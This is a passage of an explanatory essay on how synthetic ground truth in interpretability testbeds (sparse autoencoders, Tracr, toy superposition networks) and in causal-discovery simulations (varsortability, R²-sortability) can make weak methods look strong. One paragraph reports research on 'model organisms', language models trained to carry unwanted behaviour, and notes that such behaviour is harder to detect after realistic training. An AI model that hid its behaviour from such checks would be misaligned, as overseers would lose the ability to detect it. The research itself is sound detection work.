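# How synthetic ground truth misleads, and what that means for interpretability testbeds

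## Known answers and the interpretability testbeds built on them

Synthetic ground truth is a correct answer that an experimenter knows because they built it into artificial data or an artificial network. Researchers use it when they have no way to know the correct answer for the real case. They write a generator, a procedure that produces data containing a chosen cause, grouping or signal. They then run a method on that data and score how much of the planted answer it recovers. The generator, the known answer and the score together make up a testbed. Such tests are easy to run and exact, but in several sciences they have made weak methods look strong.

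Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. It depends on testbeds because nobody has the right explanation of a trained language model. Engineers choose how a model learns, but training sets the weights and leaves no record of what they mean. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *INTERPBENCH* that testing whether a procedure can tell true explanations from false ones requires networks whose true explanation is already known, and nobody knows it for the models of interest. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still found no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct answer for real models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leave open whether such explanations have an objective ground truth at all.

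### Features, superposition and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer rewrites in turn. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list passed between layers has 2,304 entries per token, so it can be pictured as an arrow in 2,304-dimensional space. Many interpretability researchers assume that a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", corresponds to a direction in that space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

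A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model could use far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can get around this limit by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. In the smallest case, the network stores two features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the features. A feature of strength 0.7 gives h = 0.7 if only the first is present and h = −0.7 if only the second is. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers x₁ when applied to h and x₂ when applied to −h. This fails when both features are present. At 0.7 each they cancel, so h is 0, the same as when neither is present.

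This does little harm when features rarely coincide. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, find that a ReLU readout in the same example approaches perfect recovery of both features as they become rarer, while every linear readout misses at least half the variance of each. Elhage and colleagues studied a slightly larger network, with five features and two dimensions, and found that it kept only the two most important features when all five were common. When each feature was absent nine times in ten, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

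A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation a into a long list z of mostly zero values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(Ea + c),  â = Dz + d

Here E and D are learned matrices, and c and d are learned constants. Each column of D, with the entry of z that multiplies it, is one latent: the column gives a direction and the entry says how active it is. In the basic version, training minimises

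‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity. The one-number example shows why the penalty is there. Two latents with directions +1 and −1 can rebuild 0.7 as 0.7 × (+1), or just as exactly as 1.7 × (+1) plus 1.0 × (−1). The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is 0.7λ for one and 2.7λ for the other. Some newer designs drop the penalty and impose sparsity directly; TopK, for instance, keeps only the k largest latents on each input. The average number of latents active on one input goes by the name L0. SAEs for real models are large: Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time. The hope behind all of them is that directions learned in this way coincide with the features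 the network itself uses.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. For example, a model should complete "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". Gupta and colleagues use a simplified circuit for this task, in which one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) detects the repeated name, another passes that name on as one to suppress, and a third raises the probability of every name except that one. On a real model, researchers usually test a proposed circuit by removing it, which should ruin performance, and by running it alone, which should preserve the behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also tested whether circuits are consistent and specific to a task. Circuits made of whole components were consistent but differed too little between unrelated tasks, while circuits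 made of single neurons were task-specific but inconsistent. Without a known answer, it is hard to decide which level of description, if either, is correct.

### Where the known answers come from

A toy model of superposition is a very small network that an experimenter trains on invented features. Elhage and colleagues trained theirs to compress n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct the originals: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Training penalized errors more heavily on important features. Because the inputs are the features themselves, anyone can read the direction the network assigns to feature i from column i of the matrix W. The experimenter chooses how the features behave (here they are mostly absent and independent of one another), but training determines how their directions are arranged, sometimes as pentagons. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it very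 unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short program, without training, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x"; for the input x, a, c, x it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network carries 14 numbers per token, of which twelve encode the input, one flags whether the token is "x", and one holds the fraction. One layer writes the flag, and a later attention head averages it. Researchers can therefore check a tool that claims to locate computations against an exact answer for each component. Lindner and colleagues compared interpretability without such models to inventing a microscope lens and never pointing it at a familiar shape.

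Planted-feature benchmarks also remove the network. The experimenter draws a set of directions, chooses a few for each sample and how strongly each is present, adds them up, and gives the sums to an SAE as if they were activations. In 2022 Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* described an early test of this type, with twice as many features as dimensions. A plain SAE recovered nearly all of them, which slightly surprised the researchers. Later benchmarks have more features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 in 768, with hierarchies and correlations among them.

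Some networks fall between compiled and ordinary ones. They learn their weights by gradient descent, but the training objective rewards them for following a known algorithm internally. Of the 86 such networks in Gupta and colleagues' collection, 85 take their algorithm from a Tracr program, and the other implements the name-completion circuit described above.

### Scores

Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to the average squared error of always predicting the mean activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. Researchers can also compute it on real models because it requires no known answer.

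The remaining scores do require one. They use cosine similarity to compare a learned direction with a true one. It is 1 when the two coincide, 0 when they are at right angles, and 0.8 when the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Conjecture took each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent and averaged these maxima, while Korznikov and colleagues counted how many exceeded 0.8. Both methods allow a single latent to be the best match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by finding the best overall one-to-one pairing of latents with features and averaging the absolute cosine within pairs. The difference can be large. If two true directions have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, and an SAE has one latent exactly on the first and another at right angles to both, averaging the nearest matches gives 0.8, while the MCC is 0.5.

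A latent can also have the right direction but activate on the wrong inputs. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which its matched feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates. If a feature occurs on 100 inputs and its latent activates on 80, of which 60 are correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.67 here.

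Explained variance, the score available on real models, is a poor measure of how many true features an SAE recovers. In the version of Korznikov and colleagues' test where every feature was equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance, yet one of those three, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were far more frequent than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

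Researchers can use testbeds to check scores as well as methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that only synthetic models allow a direct check of whether a score meant for real models tracks the quality of an SAE. Shi and colleagues report that, in one such check, a measure based on removing spurious correlations ranked a perfect dictionary, made of true directions with their exact values, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

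### From the testbed to a real model

A testbed is supposed to support an argument with two premises. The first is that the method can find answers of a certain type, because it returned something close to the planted answer. The second is that a real model resembles the generator in the respects that matter to the method. The conclusion is that what the method returns on the real model is close to the truth. The experiment supports only the first premise. Checking the second directly would require knowledge of the real model, and the testbed was needed because that knowledge was missing. Shi and colleagues therefore treat a synthetic result as establishing recovery only for the chosen generator.

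After its success on planted features, Conjecture's team trained SAEs on a six-layer language model and looked for indirect signs of recovery, such as whether SAEs of different sizes learned similar features. They did on artificial data when the sizes were right, but often did not on the language model. The report lists possible reasons, from SAEs that were too small to the absence of any consistent true features, and a co-author later strongly suspected too little training. The earlier success also came on relatively easy synthetic data, with two features per dimension. At 32 per dimension, three of the four SAE designs tested by Korznikov and colleagues failed, but the designs also differed from Conjecture's, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

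One reason a testbed result can mislead is an exploitable regularity, a side effect of the generator that reveals the answer and need not exist in real data. Tracr puts each variable on its own coordinate axes, so a tool that only inspects coordinates one at a time would appear to explain the model well. Lindner and colleagues warned evaluators to make sure that tools do not exploit this. How the testbed is built also matters for "model organisms", language models that researchers train to have some unwanted behaviour so that others can try to detect it from the model's internals. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the ease of detection depends strongly on how the training was done, and that the behaviour was often harder to find after more realistic training.

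The generator and the method may also share an assumption. An SAE describes activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, and a planted-feature benchmark generates them the same way. High recovery on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that language model activations have this structure, and some language model features appear to be circular instead. Another problem is that the planted answer may not be unique. If a different set of directions or a different circuit accounts for the data equally well, the answer is not identifiable, and a score against the planted version partly rewards a method for selecting the same answer as the experimenter from several that fit equally well.

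Real networks also contain nuisance structure, which has no bearing on the answer but can still distort a method's results. Compiled models have very little of it. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr transformer are zero.

The remaining dangers come from how people run the test. One is leakage, which occurs when people build or tune a method using information they would not have in real use. Conjecture's SAE recovered the planted features only for a certain range of the penalty λ, and the team found that range by measuring similarity to the planted features. Nobody can do that on a language model, as the team recognised, and it went on to look for substitutes. Another danger is that testers can have an interest in the outcome. The developers of a method often choose its test and tune their own method more thoroughly than its rivals. Shi and colleagues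 describe contradictory comparisons between SAEs and transcoders, a related method that imitates what a layer computes. The developers of transcoders found them as good or better, while the team behind a large public collection of SAEs found them worse. Both named unequal tuning as a possible reason.

### What failure on a testbed shows

Failures on synthetic testbeds generalize to real models better than successes do. If a method fails under favourable conditions, there is little reason to expect it to succeed under less favourable ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore proposed treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench for the same reason. Its features are linear directions by construction, as SAEs assume, yet the best design reached an F1 of only about 0.88.

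The reasoning holds only if the conditions are truly favourable, which can be contested. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on properties of real models that compiled ones lack. SynthSAEBench prescribes SAEs with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and this shortage of latents itself encourages an SAE to blend features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for real language models have the same shortage, so coping with it is part of the task.

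A failure is also more informative when another method succeeds on the same data. On SynthSAEBench, simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.97, so the information was present in the activations, though this does not prove that a method without labels could have found it. Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency test is a cleaner comparison because TopK also had no labels and recovered nearly everything, so the data cannot explain why the other three designs failed. In their unequal-frequency test no design recovered more than 43 per cent, which could mean either that the methods are weak or that the problem has no better solution.

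## Simulated causal graphs whose variances reveal the answer

Researchers in causal discovery try to infer which variables cause which others from measurements, without running experiments. They usually express the answer as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Real datasets with an agreed causal graph are rare, so researchers test their methods mainly on synthetic data. For years, the standard generator produced data in which the variances of the variables revealed most of the causal order, a pattern that methods could exploit. In real data, variances often depend on the choice of units.

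The generator is an additive noise model. Each variable equals a function of its direct causes plus an independent random term, its noise. In the linear version, a variable Y with direct causes X₁ and X₂ is

Y = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + N

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two arrows and N is the noise. To make a dataset, researchers draw a random graph, draw a weight for each arrow, and compute the variables in causal order. The method under test sees only the resulting observations and has to return the graph.

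Even unlimited observations can leave the graph undetermined. In the chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C, A and C are dependent but become independent once B is known. Graphs that imply the same independencies form a Markov equivalence class. If the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian with unknown variances, data can identify the class but not the graph within it. A method that consistently gets every arrow right in that setting must be using some other information.

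### Variance along a chain

Take the chain A → B → C with every weight equal to 1 and every noise term of variance 1:

A = N_A,  B = A + N_B,  C = B + N_C

Variances of independent terms add, so A has variance 1, B has 2 and C has 3. Sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) introduced a measure of this pattern called varsortability. It is the share of directed paths whose end variable has a higher variance than their start variable, with ties counting as half. The chain has three such paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C through B), and variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. A value of 0.5 means variance gives no information about the order, and 0 means sorting by variance reverses the order.

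Now suppose A is a length recorded in centimetres instead of metres. Its values become 100 times larger and its variance becomes 10,000, while B and C keep variances of 2 and 3. The causal relations stay the same, with a weight of 0.01 from A to B to account for the change of unit. But sorting by variance now gives B, C, A, and varsortability drops to one third.

Variance also accumulates when the weights are random. If an effect has one cause, its variance is w² times the variance of the cause, plus its own noise variance, where w is the weight of the arrow between them. Variance therefore always increases when the weight is larger than 1 in size. Benchmark designers commonly draw weights uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and give them a random sign, so two thirds of them are larger than 1 in size. The average of w² is then 1.75, so on a chain with unit noise variance, the expected variance is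 1 for the first variable, 2.75 for the second, 5.8 for the third and about 627 after ten arrows. When several paths connect two variables, their contributions could cancel, but this rarely happens when the weights are drawn independently. With noise standard deviations drawn between 0.5 and 2, Reisach and colleagues calculated that an arrow from a variable without causes points to a variable with higher variance more than 93 per cent of the time.

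The same pattern had already appeared in Causality 4 Climate, a competition at NeurIPS 2019 in which entrants had to recover causal links from time series. Ordinary regression on the raw data outperformed purpose-built causal discovery algorithms. The winning team, which included Weichwald, found that the size of a regression coefficient was a good guide to whether a link existed. The chain shows why this can happen, since regressing B on A gives a coefficient of 1, while regressing A on B divides the same covariance by B's larger variance and gives 0.5. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, describe the competition's data as strongly varsortable, and say that large coefficients are a good guide to links in real systems only if those systems are varsortable too.

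### Sorting against NOTEARS and GOLEM

To test how well variance alone could recover a causal graph, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple method, sortnregress. It sorts the variables by increasing variance, then regresses each on all those before it using Lasso, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an arrow. On the chain, the order is A, B, C. Regressing B on A gives a coefficient of 1, and regressing C on A and B gives 0 for A and 1 for B, so the method returns A → B → C. With A in centimetres, it returns B → A and B → C, which has the right connections but one arrow reversed.

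The methods they compared it with were much more elaborate. NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches for a matrix W of weights that predicts every variable from the others with the least squared error:

minimise ‖X − XW‖² / n  subject to  tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

X holds n observations of d variables, and W∘W is W with every entry squared. The expression in the constraint adds up the closed loops of arrows of every length, so it is zero only when the graph has none. This constraint turned a search over discrete graphs into a smooth optimization problem and inspired many successors. One of them, GOLEM, maximises a Gaussian likelihood. The GOLEM-EV version assumes that all noise variances are equal, and GOLEM-NV allows them to differ.

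Squared error depends on scale. For the first two variables of the chain, the graph A → B leaves all of A's variance unexplained, which is 1, plus the part of B's variance that A cannot predict, which is also 1, for a total of 2. The graph B → A leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the true graph has the lower error. Measuring A in centimetres instead of metres changes the totals to 10,001 for A → B and 5,002 for B → A, so the wrong graph has the lower error. Standardizing both variables, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, gives each graph a total of 1.5, so the score cannot distinguish them.

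For their 2021 experiments, Reisach and colleagues followed the set-ups in which NOTEARS and GOLEM had first done well. They drew graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and generated 1,000 observations from each. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in every setting. On the raw data, sortnregress matched the continuous optimization methods, both in the number of arrows that needed correcting and in how well the graph predicted the effects of interventions. On standardized data, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV became far worse. So did a greedy search that used squared error without continuous optimization, which suggests that the problem comes from the score.

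GOLEM-NV was an exception, because standardizing the data improved its results. Reisach and colleagues had predicted this from its gradients. On raw data, its first optimization steps put larger weights on arrows towards low-variance variables, and when varsortability is high, those arrows mostly point backwards. They also conjectured that the first few steps largely determine the final graph.

Standardizing is a useful diagnostic because it doesn't change which variables cause which. Other testbeds allow similar checks. In a compiled transformer, for example, one could rotate the activation space and adjust the weights to compensate. The computation would stay the same, but a tool that depended on each variable having its own coordinate axis would fail.

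Variance was also informative in non-linear simulations, where Reisach and colleagues used an even cruder method that sorted the variables by variance and drew an arrow from each one to all those after it. The table gives the structural intervention distance, which is the number of pairs of variables for which the estimated graph leads to a wrong prediction of how intervening on one would affect the other. The simulated graphs were either Erdős–Rényi graphs, which place arrows at random, or scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have many connections.

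| Graph type | Average varsortability | Errors, sorted by variance | Errors, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 1 arrow per variable | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 4 arrows per variable | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| Scale-free, 1 arrow per variable | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| Scale-free, 4 arrows per variable | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

On a widely used set of real protein measurements from human cells, for which biologists have a consensus graph, average varsortability was 0.57, close to chance. Neither the continuous methods nor the competing methods had a consistent advantage there. This is only one dataset, and its "true" graph is a matter of expert opinion, but it shows that a benchmark average of 0.94 isn't a safe guess for data from outside a simulator.

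### The dispute over the explanation

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) disputed the cause of the collapse in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization: A Sober Look and Beyond*. (Ng and Zhang had helped to develop GOLEM.) They accepted that squared error favours an arrow from lower to higher variance when there are two variables, but showed that this can fail with three. In their counterexample, P causes Q with weight 0.5 and R with weight 1, and Q causes R with weight 0.5. The noise variances of P, Q and R are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so their total variances are 0.5, 1.13 and 1.53. Variance increases along every arrow, so varsortability is 1. Yet the true graph has a squared error of 2.00, and reversing the arrow between Q and R reduces it to 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million observations each, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV returned the wrong graph every time.

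Ng and colleagues attributed the failure of NOTEARS on standardized data to unequal noise variances. Squared error is a sound score when all noise variances are equal, and an earlier theorem extends this guarantee to nearly equal variances. Standardizing divides each noise variance by the total variance of its variable. On the chain A → B → C, noise variances of 1, 1 and 1 become 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the largest is three times the smallest. On random graphs of 50 variables, with settings like those used in 2021, they found that this ratio averaged about 2,079. NOTEARS has no guarantee with variances this unequal, so its failure did not surprise them.

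They also showed that GOLEM-NV can fail badly on highly varsortable data. With varsortability at 0.97 and a million observations, its output needed about 120 corrections. An empty graph would have needed 50, and the output of PC, a classical method based on independence tests, needed fewer than two. GOLEM-NV did well when its optimization started from a good solution. Its developers had started it from GOLEM-EV's output, and Ng and colleagues now think this explains its early success.

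Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, found some support for the noise explanation. They built sets of simulated systems with identical variances and an average varsortability of 0.99 but different noise variances. NOTEARS did worse on the systems with the very unequal noise that standardizing produces. High varsortability is therefore not enough for these methods to succeed, and losing it is not the only reason they fail on standardized data.

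However, this does little to restore the original benchmark results. Equal noise variances also depend on scale, and changing the unit of one variable makes them unequal. Herman and colleagues add that an algorithm that assumes equal noise variances implicitly assumes sortability. On either explanation, the simulator supplied information about scale that a user with real measurements would often lack. NOTEARS and its successors also usually delete any arrow with an estimated weight below 0.3, and the generator never drew a weight below 0.5. Ng and colleagues say this may have made comparisons with older methods unfair, since the cutoff implicitly relies on knowing the range of the weights.

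### What standardizing leaves behind

After 2021 many researchers began to standardize their synthetic data, which removes the differences in variance but leaves every correlation unchanged. On the chain, the correlation between A and B is 1/√(1 × 2) = 0.71, and the correlation between B and C is 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82. Correlations rise in the causal direction because each variable's noise is the same size while the total variance grows. Noise makes up half the variance of B and a third of the variance of C, and it would make up a tenth of the variance of the tenth variable in a longer chain. If the chain ran the other way with the same weights, the larger correlation would be between A and B. Anyone who knows how the generator chooses its weights can therefore tell the two chains apart, although they belong to the same equivalence class.

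Ormaniec and colleagues proved a version of this for graphs that have no loops even when one ignores the direction of the arrows. If all noise variances are equal before standardizing and every weight has an absolute value greater than 1, the standardized data determine the direction of all but at most one arrow in each connected group of arrows that the equivalence class leaves open.

In *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) proposed R²-sortability as a measure of the remaining pattern. It has the same definition as varsortability, with R² in place of variance. A variable's R² is the share of its variance that a regression on all the other variables explains, and it does not depend on units.

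Sorting by R² only partly recovers the causal order of the three-variable chain. R² is 0.50 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.67 for C. B has the highest value because it can be predicted from a neighbour on each side, while C has only one neighbour. R² rises from A to B and from A to C but falls from B to C, so R²-sortability is two thirds. Sorting by R² gives the order A, C, B, and the regression step then returns A → B, which is correct, C → B, which is reversed, and A → C, which should not exist.

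Sorting by R² works better on larger random graphs. Reisach and colleagues tested it in 2023 on 1,000 standardized datasets, each from a graph of 20 variables and about 40 arrows. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with R²-sortability near 1, sorting by R² outperformed PC and matched or beat FGES, an established greedy search. On scale-free graphs it outperformed both except where R²-sortability was lowest. They also proved that the R² of the last variable in a chain approaches 1 as the chain grows, if the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is positive. The usual benchmark weights, between 0.5 and 2, meet this condition with an average of about 0.15. The weights in their own experiment, between 0.5 and 1, did not meet it, yet many of the datasets still had an R²-sortability well above 0.5.

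On the protein data R²-sortability was 0.82, which might seem promising, but the large differences between methods disappeared. Sorting by R² gave an average structural intervention distance of 48.1, compared with 43.7 for PC, 52.6 for a random order and 53 for a graph with no arrows at all. (Average varsortability over resampled versions of the data was 0.65 this time, somewhat higher than the 0.57 of 2021.)

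### Generators that standardize as they go

Ormaniec and colleagues moved the standardization inside the generator. Their internally standardized model rescales each variable to variance 1 before using it to compute its effects. In the chain, B = A + N_B has variance 2, so the generator divides it by √2. C, like B, is then the sum of a cause with variance 1 and noise with variance 1, so the correlations between A and B and between B and C are both 0.71. R² is 0.50 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.50 for C, which gives an R²-sortability of exactly 0.5.

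They proved that this holds in general for loop-free graphs with Gaussian noise of equal variance. Every other graph in the equivalence class can produce the same data with the same weights, so knowing how the generator draws its weights no longer helps to tell the graphs apart. They also proved that noise always accounts for some of each variable's variance. If all weights are at most w in size, no variable has more than m direct causes, and the noise variance is σ², then the causes explain at most 1 − σ²/(m²w² + σ²) of any variable's variance. With one cause, unit noise and weights up to 2, the limit is 80 per cent.

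It is less clear how well the repair works on denser graphs. Ormaniec and colleagues found R²-sortability near 0.5 on the common types of graph. Herman and colleagues found a mild tendency for R² to fall, rather than rise, along the causal order, and this tendency grew stronger with density. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, then reported high R²-sortability for the same generator. They drew only positive weights, while Ormaniec and colleagues drew both signs, which may partly explain the difference. If so, whether this generator reveals the causal order depends on settings that a benchmark designer might choose without much thought.

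Earlier repairs had similar side effects. One rescales each variable as if its causes were independent, and another fixes the share of noise at one half. Herman and colleagues found reversed R²-sortability with both. Their own generator randomly draws the share of each variable's variance that comes from its direct causes, divides that share among them, and sets every variance to 1. It also produces mildly reversed R²-sortability, which they argue real data should show. A variable with many effects is easy to reconstruct because the separate noise terms of its effects partly average out, while a variable with many causes always keeps its own noise, which its causes cannot predict.

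They also reran several discovery methods on data from each generator. On the standard one NOTEARS was far ahead of everything except BOSS, a search over orderings. On all the repaired ones its score fell sharply, and BOSS also lost ground, though much less. This is stronger evidence than the original standardization test, since the repaired generators differ from one another in many ways and NOTEARS declined on every one. (How whole rankings of methods respond to violated assumptions is a wider question.)

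All these repairs change the weights and noise but keep the random graphs, and Reisach and colleagues found in 2026 that the graphs reveal the order as well. They define a variable's relatives as all the descendants of its ancestors, counting the variable as its own ancestor. In A → C ← B, A's relatives are A and C, B's are B and C, and C's are all three. The number of relatives never falls along an arrow. It can stay the same, as on a chain, where every variable is related to every other, but it usually rises on random graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, a range that covers many published simulations.

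A variable's number of relatives can be estimated just by counting the variables significantly correlated with it. For graphs with one or two arrows per variable, sorting by that count and then regressing came close to the best method in the comparison on raw, standardized and internally standardized data. Reisach and colleagues also proved that if the number of relatives rises along every arrow, the equivalence class contains only one graph. This affects even methods that don't use variance, because finding the class then means finding the whole graph.

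### Artifact or assumption

By late 2026 researchers agreed that the standard simulations reveal the causal order, but disagreed about what to do. Herman and colleagues regard varsortability as an artifact with no physical meaning. How many ancestors a variable has in a model depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller drops A from the chain, B becomes the first variable, but its variance is still 2. Herman and colleagues see no reason for a real system's variances to follow a structure that changes with the modeller's choices.

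Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, question whether sortability should always be removed. Many established methods also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Nobody can test this assumption, but the field accepts it as a basic starting point. Some real data do seem to be sortable, and researchers who know the order of events have a causal order without any statistics. The evidence from real systems is thin and mixed. Herman and colleagues cite earlier measurements on river flows and on a purpose-built physical apparatus, which were at opposite extremes of sortability. In the graphs of real or realistic systems that Reisach and colleagues examined, scores for sorting by relatives ranged from 0.50, for the protein network, to 0.96.

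Kugler and colleagues also show how a benchmark can favour a method for a reason unrelated to the method's design. They generated data with non-Gaussian noise, which suits DirectLiNGAM because it uses non-Gaussianity to identify every arrow. They compared it with FLOP, which is designed to find only the equivalence class, and had FLOP pick a graph from that class at random. FLOP still won on random graphs of 50 variables, because the classes were so small that picking at random reduced its accuracy only slightly. On a plain chain of 50 variables, where the class contains 50 graphs, DirectLiNGAM won because FLOP recovered the right connections but chose their directions at random.

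They conjecture that designers can shift such artifacts but never eliminate them, since any choice of graphs and weights will suit some methods better than others. For example, internal standardization narrows the range of effective weights, and within that range some real causal links leave only faint statistical traces. The conjecture is unproven, but it fits the results since 2021. Standardizing removed the variance pattern but left an artifact in R², and fixing that left one in the number of relatives. They recommend stating the generator's settings as assumptions and varying them gradually until each method fails.

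Some recent work does part of this. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) measures varsortability in its own time-series benchmark and removes it by standardizing, though standardizing leaves any pattern in the correlations intact. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) adapts Herman and colleagues' generator to produce data at several levels of R²-sortability and reports results for each. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) compares its new method, GLIDE, with sorting by variance and by R² on graphs of 500 variables. GLIDE beat variance sorting in three of four cases, and the paper concludes that its performance is relatively independent of sortability. But a method that uses the variances could still beat variance sorting by using other information as well, so the comparison doesn't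 show whether GLIDE relies on them. Running GLIDE on the same data before and after standardizing would test this directly.

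## A toy network that exploited an accident in its own labels

Interpretability has a close parallel to the causal simulations whose variances revealed the answer. To test their method of splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025) trained a small network that appeared to compute 100 non-linear functions with only 50 neurons. Another team, which included one of the original authors, later traced the network's apparent success to a random term that its architecture had added to the training labels.

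### More functions than neurons

A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. A neuron here applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs. Like storing features in superposition, this relies on few inputs being active at once.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) shows how neurons can share work. He trained a network with 1,000 neurons to compute the logical AND of every pair among 100 inputs, which makes 4,950 functions. Each neuron learned one of two weights for each input, one positive and one negative, in no visible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: A has positive weights on both inputs, B₁ only on the first, B₂ only on the second, and C on neither. With weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a constant of 0.05, which are close to the learned values, A gives 0.25 when both inputs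 are on and the other groups give 0. When only the first is on, A and B₁ give 0.15 and the others give 0. When neither is on, all four give 0.05. A + C − B₁ − B₂ is therefore 0.25 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so multiplying it by four gives the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which partly averages out over the many neurons in each group.

Braun and colleagues chose a simpler task. Their network has 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99 per cent of the time and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. Output i should equal xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix W_E embeds the inputs in 1,000 dimensions, giving each input its own unit vector. Fifty neurons read from this space and write back to it, and the transpose of W_E reads off the outputs. A residual connection carries the embedded inputs past the neurons unchanged. This connection is supposed to supply the xᵢ part of each output,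 so that the neurons only have to compute the ReLU part.

One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly. The "naive" solution therefore assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, the squared error is ReLU(x)², which on average equals

½ ∫₋₁¹ ReLU(x)² dx = ½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.1667

Half the inputs have this error and half have none, so the naive loss is 0.0833 per active input. The trained network's loss was about 0.06. It also treated all inputs nearly alike. Setting any one of them to 1 gave an output of roughly 1.6, where the target was 2. If 50 separate neurons can't do better than 0.0833, a lower loss seems to require neurons that handle more than one input.

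Braun and colleagues called their network's solution "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. They also said they had chosen 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the naive baseline at that size. This is a reason for care, because they had set the generator partly by whether it produced the effect they wanted to study.

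### How the labels became mixed

The accident is in the residual connection. If W_in and W_out are the neurons' weights as seen from the inputs and outputs, the network computes

ŷ = W_EᵀW_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in x)

The first term would equal x if the 100 embedding directions were at right angles to one another. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Suppose the directions for inputs 1 and 2 overlap by 0.03, and only input 1 is active, with value 1. The residual connection correctly gives 1 on output 1 but also puts 0.03 on output 2, where the target is 0. The neurons would have to add −0.03 to output 2 to remove that error.

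Subtracting the residual term from the target shows what the neurons are really trained to produce:

x + ReLU(x) − W_EᵀW_E x = ReLU(x) + Mx,  where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

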